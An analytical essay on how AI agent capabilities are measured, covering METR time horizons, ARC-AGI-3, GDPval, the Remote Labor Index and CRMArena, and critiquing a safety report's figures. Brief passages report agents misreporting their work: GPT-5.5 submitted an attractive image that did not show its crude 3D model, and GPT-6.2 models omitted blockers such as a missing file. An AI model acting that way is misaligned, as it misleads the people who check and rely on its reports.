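These experiments use school mathematics, logos and trivia, which are all common in training data, so they don't test how a system handles a kind of task it has never met. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer, because it places an agent in a game-like environment without explaining the rules or the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%.

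By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard software and 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both results from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher with the standard software, at 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

The perfect score shows that at least one current model can work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment, so the lower scores point to a different weakness. GPT-6 Astra had scored much higher when the software preserved its reasoning between steps. If the same factor explains the November results, the model still struggles mostly with retaining what it has learned, which also matters when agents lose track of what they are doing in long tasks.

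But the rise from under 1% does not quite show that models became good at handling surprises, because by November developers had known the format for eight months and could prepare for it, even if the particular environments were new to the model. The March score therefore better indicates how a system will do on a truly new kind of task. The November score better indicates how quickly developers can remove such a weakness once someone has identified it. Models may have a similar weakness on a company's own unusual task if no developer is working on it.

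### New mathematics

The Report's table of limitations includes mathematics that needs "novel insight". Unsolved problems are a good test of this limitation, because a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody had found.

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which computer scientists had tried to settle for more than 20 years. The proof has a computer-checkable version in Lean. The conjecture concerns problems in which a computer must satisfy as many constraints as possible at once. It implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than the standard methods guarantee is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had spent years on the conjecture, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Such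 a construction would ordinarily count as a "novel insight".

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September is a less clear test of originality. About 10,000 agents found a proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. But the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen, as Live Science reports in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The dispute is about where the idea came from, not whether the proof is correct.

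The Unique Games proof refutes the entry as the Report worded it, because a single clear counterexample disproves a claim that systems "cannot" do something. One proof does not show how often they succeed, and GPT-6 Astra's 3% on the Erdős problems was far from reliable.

Unreliable attempts are also less of a problem in mathematics than in most other work. If thousands of agents produce mostly wrong arguments, a proof checker can discard the wrong ones and keep the one that works. No equivalent program can check a summary of a legal case or a reply to a worried patient. The mathematical results of 2026 therefore do not contradict the Report's separate entry on writing text without false statements "with very high reliability", because they did not require that kind of reliability.

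## How long a task agents can finish, and how often

Most people who give a job to an AI agent have no proof checker to discard its failures, so they need to know how often the agent will finish the job. Bengio and colleagues mainly measure this by the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). An agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours if it completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Agents usually work several times faster than people, so a time horizon describes how difficult the work is, not how long an agent can run unattended.

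### How METR measures time horizons

The study used 170 research and software tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a programmer 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names. Another 97 come from a collection called HCAST and take between one minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems from a benchmark called RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours.

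METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks. They had about five years' experience on average, and their 800 or so attempts took 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, a kind of average that gives very slow attempts less weight. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the length themselves.

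The professionals also failed often, succeeding in only 286 of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. An agent that completes half of such tasks is therefore not obviously less reliable than an outside professional hired to do them. METR leaves the failed attempts out of its time estimates, which may make the tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for these failures would raise the models' time horizons by 28–47%.

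Kwa and colleagues then ran each of 12 leading models, released between 2019 and 2025, about eight times on every task. They scored each attempt as a success or a failure and fitted a curve to each model's results to estimate the task length at which it would succeed half the time. This length, the 50% horizon, rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled about every seven months on average (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

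The doubling time is more certain than any single model's horizon. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but the rate of growth will hardly change. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every set of assumptions, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

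### The success curve

METR's curve gives the probability *P* that an agent completes a task that takes a person time *t*:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^b)

Here *T50* is the 50% time horizon, and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In §1.2, Bengio and colleagues report that the most capable systems succeed half the time on software tasks of "just over two hours" and 80% of the time on tasks of about 25 minutes. These figures match METR's results for GPT-5, which the forum user tdo (2025) lists in *tdko's Shortform* as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes.

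The curve can be reconstructed with the longer horizon rounded to 135 minutes. For *P* to equal 0.8 at 25 minutes, (25/135)^b must equal 0.25, because 1/1.25 = 0.8. Taking logarithms gives b = ln(0.25) / ln(25/135), or about 0.82. For a four-hour task, (240/135)^0.82 is about 1.6, so the chance of success is 1/2.6, or about 38%.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler model, in which an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in any minute of any task. Its chance of success then halves with every additional 135 minutes, so P(t) = 0.5^(t / T50). The two models give the same chance of success at 135 minutes but differ elsewhere.

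| | METR's curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Longest task with 80% success | 25 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Success on a four-hour task | 38% | 29% |
| Success on an eight-hour task | 26% | 9% |
| Longest task with 99% success (extrapolated) | About half a minute | About two minutes |

The 99% figures are extrapolations, not measurements. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, and far fewer than 1% of them could be faulty, according to a January 2026 note on the method's limits by one of the study's lead authors (METR, 2026). If 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. Half a minute is also around where METR's very short tasks end and the longer HCAST tasks begin, and success rates jump at that point.

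The 80% figure is more secure, but it also comes from METR's curve rather than a separate measurement. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so better results on very long tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% horizon, even if the model did no worse on short tasks. Because the 25-minute figure comes from this curve, it can't show which column of the table is right.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, but outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. An 80% horizon of 25 minutes is therefore imprecise, because a small change in success rate could move it a long way.

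This finding also affects how to interpret one of the Report's headline results. Bengio and colleagues write that agents could complete tasks of about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Most of this roughly threefold increase lies in the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder, so the underlying improvement was probably smaller than it sounds. By the same reasoning, the later rise from half an hour to several hours was a larger improvement than the same multiple would be for shorter tasks.

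Any single curve also hides large differences between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knows which tasks suit the agent can therefore expect it to succeed on them much more than 50% of the time. These differences also help explain why METR's curve falls slowly at long task lengths, since the agent can keep succeeding on long tasks of a kind it does well.

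### The Report's figure for four hours

The technical supplement to §1.3 gives a much lower success rate for four-hour tasks than either model does. Bengio and colleagues write that AI models that succeed half the time on 2.5-hour tasks "fall below 25% at four hours", but they do not explain how they arrived at this figure.

The supplement also puts the 80% horizon at 20–30 minutes. That figure can't lie on the same curve, of the kind METR uses, as 50% success at 2.5 hours and 25% at four hours. If success is 80% at 25 minutes and 50% at 2.5 hours, METR's formula gives about 41% at four hours. A constant failure rate with the same 50% horizon gives 33%. A METR curve that fell from 50% at 2.5 hours to 25% at four would put the 80% horizon at about 83 minutes.

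The supplement may have used raw success rates for the few tasks that take about four hours, which could easily fall below the fitted curve. Since it doesn't show how it derived its figure, 35–40% is a better estimate for the models of late 2025. The supplement also overstates the decline when it says success rates "drop sharply" beyond the horizon. On METR's curve for GPT-5, the success rate does not fall to 25% until tasks take about eight and a half hours.

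### What "reliably" means

The Report's headline claim that agents can "reliably complete some tasks" of about half an hour is based on the 80% success rate, which Bengio and colleagues consider too low for much unsupervised professional work. The Report's press release mentions tasks of "multiple hours", which fits the 50% horizon but not the 80% one. A reader could therefore conclude that agents reliably complete tasks of multiple hours, which no figure in the Report supports.

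The word "some" makes the sentence about half-hour tasks easier to defend. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks lasting around two hours, so agents could reliably complete some tasks much longer than half an hour. But a reader who doesn't know which tasks "some" refers to will probably think the sentence covers half-hour tasks in general.

Whether an 80% success rate is good enough depends mostly on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a task takes a person 30 minutes, checking the agent's version takes 5, and the person redoes every failure from scratch. The person then spends an average of 5 minutes plus 20% of 30, or 11 minutes, so the agent saves 19 minutes per task. If checking takes 25 minutes, the average rises to 31 minutes and the agent saves no time.

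According to METR's note, some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes are damaging and hard to spot. METR also says that doubling the time horizon does not halve the human work, since agents tend to fail in more complicated ways on longer tasks, and those failures take people longer to fix.

### Pop-ups, lost progress and messy work

Bengio and colleagues write that agents fail at long tasks because they lose track of their progress and cannot reliably deal with unexpected events, such as pop-up advertisements.

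The Report does not give the share of tasks that pop-ups derailed, so the example shows that such failures occur, not how often. Longer tasks are more exposed to them, because every extra page is another chance to meet an obstacle. Closing a pop-up also depends on seeing it and clicking in the right place, and agents have been far worse at this than at programming. METR's note puts time horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because of poor perception. At that ratio, an agent with a 135-minute software horizon would have a visual computer use horizon of between one and three and a half minutes.

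The evidence about losing track is better. Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and by o1, OpenAI's reasoning model from 2024. In 12 of its 31 sampled failures, GPT-4 had repeated an action that had already failed, compared with only 2 of 32 for o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, compared with about a quarter of GPT-4's. The comparison isn't entirely fair because o1 failed on harder tasks, but it suggests that developers had largely fixed the repetition while giving up early remained common.

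The Report's other concern is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, so the results may overstate progress. Kwa and colleagues tested part of this concern by scoring their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, which suggests that the study overstates the length of real tasks agents can do rather than how fast they are improving. This is only moderately reassuring, because even the messiest tasks were self-contained and automatically scored. In later work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it assessed their work as a whole instead of using an automatic score.

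How long a task takes a person also depends on how well they know the work. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, hired contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times. A "two-hour" task of this kind might take a maintainer only 7 to 24 minutes, so an employer who takes it to mean two hours of an experienced employee's work will expect too much from the agent.

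The Report also cites an AI research benchmark on which agents did better than people at "two-hour tasks" but worse at eight-hour ones. The description fits RE-Bench, but Kwa and colleagues describe all seven of its tasks as eight hours long. If the Report does mean RE-Bench, the two and eight hours are presumably different time limits for the same problems. The result would then show that people gained more than agents from six more hours, not that agents could handle only short problems. That fits the Report's point about agents losing track, since someone who keeps a problem in mind can build on the first two hours.

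Kwa and colleagues were already using RE-Bench in March 2025, so the comparison probably involves agents much weaker than today's. It is no longer a good guide to whether agents can make use of a full working day.

### Time horizons in 2026

METR revised its measurements shortly before the Report came out, but too late for the Report to use the new figures. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The new tasks raised GPT-5's estimated 50% horizon from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed.

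The table gives revised estimates for three models. It also includes a slightly later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
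| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March, so later estimates for the first three models may differ a little. A more serious limitation is that the intervals for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 overlap widely, so the table can't show that the horizon more than doubled between them, though it almost certainly rose.

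The intervals are so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. Of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four consistently, according to Cotra. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the others take. If those estimates are systematically wrong, the apparent speed of recent progress is wrong too.

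In the revised data, the 50% horizon has doubled about every four months (131 days) since 2023, though the average since 2019 is still close to seven months. The Report's figure is therefore a fair long-run average but probably understates the pace of recent models. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks, since the old set gives 165 days for the period from 2023.

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may also have widened. In the original study, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter. METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and about one hour at 80%, a fourteenfold gap. If these estimates are right, models could now complete some very long tasks but had not become nearly as dependable on shorter ones. But METR's two-number curve could exaggerate the gap, for the reason given in METR's note, and the flat range that Nguyen and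 Fithian found could distort it further.

In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, it published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

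METR's update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at work that requires judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who helped write the Report, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on the open-ended ones.

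These results support the Report's warning about tidy tasks better than the messiness scores did. A developer can train a model extensively on tasks that a program can mark, but has no such easy way to teach it to choose a useful research question. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1, but similarly limited that judgment to "verifiable tasks".

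### The forecasts for 2027 and 2030

Bengio and colleagues project that agents will complete tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030, both at an 80% success rate. If the length of task agents can finish starts at half an hour at the end of 2025 and doubles every seven months, it reaches about five hours by the end of 2027 and nearly 60 hours, or seven working days, by the start of 2030. If it doubles every 131 days instead, it reaches 24 hours, or three working days, by the end of 2027.

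The 2027 projection is for an 80% success rate, and at that rate Opus 4.6 has an estimated horizon of one hour. Its 12-hour horizon is for a 50% success rate, so it does not mean that the projection came true early. Still, one hour was twice the Report's half-hour, only about three months after the Report stopped collecting evidence, so even at 80% progress was well ahead of the trend of doubling every seven months.

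Forecasts of the time horizon at 50% success have gone out of date faster. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March, Opus 4.6 had made this look much too cautious, and Cotra guessed that the year-end horizon would exceed 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. The original study had extrapolated that the horizon would reach a month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

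Data from inside AI companies suggest shorter time horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. That is rapid improvement, but it puts the 50% horizon for this work at no more than a few hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such data with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. It finds that, at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google.

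Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. Part of the 33-fold gap between METR's and OpenAI's figures may come from whose working time each is based on. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the work well, METR's contractors might need 5 to 18 times as long for the same task, as they did on METR's own code, and that would explain much of the gap. The rest could come from messier work or from extrapolating beyond the range METR can measure. Either way, an employer should give more weight to OpenAI's internal figures, because they describe tasks that people wanted done.

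The multi-day projects entry in the Report's table of limitations no longer holds as a general statement. Cotra points to agents that wrote a web browser and a C compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. Either would have taken a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect and the projects had unusually exact specifications, so they don't show that agents can take on any project of that length. They also don't contradict the Report's more careful statement in §1.2 that *reliable* automation of long or complex tasks remained infeasible. The 80% horizons and OpenAI's 46% both support that statement.

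Very long projects may also need a different measure. Cotra argues that few tasks take one person a year of continuous thought, because people divide most large projects into pieces that last a few weeks. If agents could reliably do 80 hours of work, some could plan a project and assign its pieces to others, and there might be no obvious limit to the project's size. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole could take two months.

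## Tests that imitate paid work

METR's time horizons mostly cover software tasks that a program can score. Most office work is of other kinds and has no automatic score, so researchers have built tests that imitate it. An agent may have to search a simulated company's records, write the kind of report a professional writes, or redo a job that a client once paid a freelancer to do. Bengio and colleagues cite such tests as an attempt to close the evaluation gap.

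### Simulated customer service

As examples of poor results on realistic tasks, the First Key Update of October 2025 reported that the best agents completed fewer than 40% of tasks in simulated customer service, 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm, and 12% of open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip. In an article about their update, Bengio and colleagues gave "below 40%" as the success rate on realistic workplace benchmarks in general.

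The customer-service figure comes from *CRMArena* (Huang, Prabhakar, Dhawan and colleagues, 2025). CRM stands for customer relationship management, the software in which companies keep records of their customers, orders and complaints. *CRMWeaver* (2025), a later paper on training agents for this kind of work, describes the test as a simulated customer-service department that uses Salesforce, a common CRM product. Experts designed nine kinds of task, and the records fall into 16 linked categories, so an agent may have to combine records from several categories to find an answer. The agent in *CRMWeaver* has three tools, for searching the records, calculating dates and submitting a final answer, so its work is closer to an analyst's than to talking with customers.

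A successor, *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), adds sales and price quotations and tests conversations separately from single requests. Leading agents succeeded on about 58% of tasks when they received the whole request at once, but only about 35% when they had to work through several exchanges. With a single request, the best agents succeeded on more than 83% of tasks that involved carrying out a set workflow. The First Key Update's "fewer than 40%" therefore fits conversations better than single requests, for which it was probably already too low.

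The success rate also doesn't measure whether agents protect confidential information. Agents in *CRMArena-Pro* showed little awareness of which information was confidential, and prompts that made them more careful often made them worse at the task. An employer would need both results, because an agent that answers the question but reveals another customer's data has not done the job.

Bengio and colleagues say the scores are low partly because AI systems lack continuity and cannot build up knowledge of an organisation as human colleagues do. This is a good reason to doubt that an agent could hold a job for a year, but it explains failure on a standalone task less well, because a person attempting that task for the first time would not know the organisation either.

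### GDPval: comparison with a professional

The February 2026 edition cites four newer tests in one sentence of §1.2, without giving their scores. GDPval and the AI Productivity Index (APEX) measure performance on "economically valuable tasks", and the Remote Labor Index and UpBench measure performance on remote freelance work. The report marks all four references with the asterisk it uses for industry-affiliated work.

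OpenAI's GDPval, named after gross domestic product, covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. According to *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks from their own work, and each task went through about five human reviews. A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the document or other product that a professional made in response. Brand and Burnham (2026) summarise one example in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, in which an account manager at a medical equipment company must prepare a quote from a price list and make sure it meets international health standards.

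Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with the human's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The main score is the share of comparisons in which they judged the AI's work to be as good as the human's or better. When the benchmark launched, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with 47.6% on a set of 220 tasks. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

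OpenAI was testing its own products, but a competitor's model won, which makes deliberate favouritism unlikely. The experts' judgements are less certain, since two experts agreed only 71% of the time. Some could probably also guess which work came from an AI, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models used many dashes.

Work that loses a comparison on GDPval can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate the work on which GPT-5 had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", which covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, the new expert preferred the AI's version. The rest, nearly half, rated the work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. If the same proportions held for a model that lost half its comparisons, about 15% of its work would be unfit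 for use, including 1% to 2% that would be dangerous.

The paper also estimates how much time a professional would save by trying the AI first. Doing a task unaided took an average of 404 minutes. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, but checking its work took 109, and the professional would have to redo the 61% of tasks on which it fell short. The expected total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so trying GPT-5 first would save only 11% of the professional's time even though the model is 90 times as fast. If the model scored 74% with the same times for writing and checking, the total would fall to about 220 minutes. This estimate ignores the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the checker misses.

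### The Remote Labor Index: acceptance by a client

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, used finished jobs instead of newly written tasks. Researchers at CAIS and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41. The 240 projects in the test, most of which came from these freelancers, each include a brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. On average, a project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, although half took no more than 11.5 hours. One of the longest was to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations from photographs.

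Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's. The AI's work passes if at least two of them decide that it meets the brief as well as the professional's did and that "a reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, and GPT-5 had 1.7%. Manus's successful projects were worth $1,720 out of $143,991, or 1.2%, so it mostly succeeded on the cheaper ones. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%, and one video was eight seconds long instead of eight minutes.

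The evaluators agreed 94% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of careful judgement than it seems, because nearly every project failed and two evaluators who rejected everything would always agree. They averaged 11 minutes per decision, which is enough to notice that a video lasts only eight seconds but may not be enough to find a subtle error in an architect's plan. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

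Scores rose quickly in 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, less than eight months after the launch. On the current leaderboard from Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, Claude Opus 5.5 is first with 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra is second with 20.83%. These scores correspond to 51 and 50 of the 240 projects, so the two models are nearly tied and both still fail almost four in five.

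More time and better tools account for part of the rise. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed, according to Brand and Burnham. Fable 5 had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised its drafts. Opus 4.8 had these advantages too, but Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high. Fable 5's spending limit was three times as large, but mainly because the model costs more to run, so most of the difference between their scores probably comes from the model.

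CAIS also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in roughly the right order but gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and supply realistic pictures of the design. It made a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that did not show that model. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to discover the mismatch, and the AI judge could not reliably operate the software.

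### Working code that a project cannot use

For programming, Bengio and colleagues cite METR's *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (Rein, 2025). The study compared automatic tests of whether an agent's code works with a review of everything a real project would need. The agent could write working code, but people still had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a project could use it.

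METR presented the study as a step towards reconciling its own results, which showed agents completing ever longer tasks while AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Code that works but is unfinished could explain both. For example, an agent might write a change that passes every test and would have taken a programmer 60 minutes. If the programmer spends 15 minutes explaining the task and reading the result, then 50 minutes cleaning it up, the agent passes the benchmark even though the work took five minutes longer than it would have without AI.

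This evidence differs from METR's later study of maintainers, who only had to accept or reject each change. A rejected change can need two minutes of reformatting or a day of rewriting, and whether the agent was worth using depends on how much work remains. Bengio and colleagues do not say how long the repairs took, so their summary supports the claim that passing tests is not enough, but it cannot be used to estimate the time lost.

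Developers can also fix some of these faults with little effort. In a GDPval experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting, and had it choose the best of four attempts. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's score rose by five percentage points. Poor formatting can therefore be partly fixed with better instructions, but poorly structured code may take longer to fix.

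On 27 October 2026, Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether maintainers would accept AI-written code changes. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Scale Labs lists the slightly older Fable 5.1 at 99.1% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a more conventional programming test, though here too the tests differ in both tasks and grading.

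The 49.1% isn't a decline from the 53.5% that Fable 5 scored on FrontierCode 1.1, because the two versions are different tests. A person might not score 100% either. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the original human repairs, so a score of about half may be closer to human performance than it looks.

### Why the tests disagree

GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval but at most 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Brand and Burnham and to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The model used a higher effort setting on GDPval, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. People judged the work on both tests, so a faulty AI judge can't explain it either.

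Brand and Burnham compare these two tests with APEX-Agents, a relative of the APEX test that the Report cites.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Mostly research and writing | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | Mostly design, video, audio and other media |
| Source of tasks | Professionals wrote them | Professionals wrote them, with revisions to make them harder for AI | Real freelance projects |
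| Files supplied | Only relevant ones | Relevant ones among many others | Only relevant ones |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Judge | Experts | An AI model with a checklist | Human evaluators |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The kind of work probably matters most. The Remote Labor Index favours projects whose results an evaluator can see or hear, and it leaves out back-end programming, which builds the parts of a website or app that users don't see. It therefore contains a lot of media work, which models do poorly, and less of the programming and writing they do well. The models' few early successes included sound effects, logos, reports and interactive charts.

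The length of Remote Labor Index projects, which average 29 hours, is not enough to explain the models' low scores. On GDPval, models did best on tasks of under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones, much as METR's time horizons would predict. But CAIS found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. Models failed at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours.

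The tests also differ in whether the agent has to find out what matters. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks in the table, yet its best score was less than half of GDPval's. Its agents work among duplicate files and documents from unrelated projects, as many office workers do. The revisions to make its tasks harder must also have lowered the scores. Patwardhan and colleagues tested missing context more directly by cutting GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length on average, for example by leaving out where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

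GDPval has a stricter standard of success than the Remote Labor Index, even though AI systems score higher on it. An adequate report that is slightly worse than an expert's loses on GDPval, whereas the Remote Labor Index allows somewhat lower quality if a client would still accept the work. Judging GDPval by the client's standard would probably raise its scores and widen the gap, so the gap must come mainly from differences in the work and the conditions.

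The lack of partial credit affects how fast scores appear to rise. Suppose a project has ten essential parts and an agent has the same independent chance *p* of getting each one right. It completes the whole project with probability *p*^10. An automation rate of 2.5% then corresponds to a *p* of about 69%, and a rate of 21.25% to about 86%. The automation rate rises more than eightfold, but a checklist that gave credit for each part would show an increase of only 17 percentage points. Which measure is more useful depends on whether the user is a client who needs the complete video or an editor who is happy to finish the last two parts.

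Mazeika and colleagues found signs of such partial progress at launch. When evaluators compared two AI versions of the same project, they usually preferred the work of newer models, even though nearly all of it failed.

### What the tests leave out

In all three tests in the table, the agent receives one set of instructions and submits one result. A freelancer can ask the client what "modern" means and revise a design that the client dislikes. Without that exchange, a test may underestimate an agent that would have corrected its work after one comment, or overestimate an agent that never notices when it needs to ask. Another benchmark, HiL-Bench, tests whether agents recognise missing information and ask about it. Scale Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 65% and the leader, Muse Wonder 1.0, scored 80%.

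The designers also removed work that is hard to test. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring and project management, which depend on clients or teammates. GDPval excludes tasks that need specialised company software, personal data or much unwritten knowledge. CAIS writes that the rise in the automation rate "directly captures" how quickly the automation of remote work is advancing. That claim is too strong for a test with these exclusions. Brand and Burnham conclude more modestly that high scores would mean professionals delegate more tasks and spend more time planning and checking, not that AI could take over whole jobs.

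Checking is harder if an agent does not report what went wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI tested its new GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol models in simulated workplaces and found that they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

A score for the finished product can miss this fault. If an agent can't open the March sales figures and writes the annual report without them, the report may still look complete. A manager who knew the file was missing would have supplied it in a minute. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. A company that uses the same models through other software may have to write such instructions itself.

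## Trials of people working with AI

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index score work that an AI system does alone. Many people instead ask AI for help, decide how much of the answer to trust, and do the rest themselves. Researchers test whether this helps people work better or faster by comparing those who have AI with those who don't. The Report's glossary calls this an "uplift study".

In §1.2, Bengio and colleagues call the evidence on how AI augments human abilities "inconclusive". They write that many studies confirm a benefit, but they also cite a trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down.

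### Why a model's own score is not enough

The Report also states that a model's accuracy alone does not reliably predict how well a person will do with its help. The evidence comes from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which turned 396 MMLU questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement into conversations. In the main study, 650 people recruited online each answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. They received $5 for taking part and ten cents for each correct answer. Each model also answered every question 50 times with no person involved.

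When the models were tested alone, GPT-4o was on average 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. When people used the models, the difference shrank to nine points, or to five if they had first tried the question themselves. In mathematics, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone.

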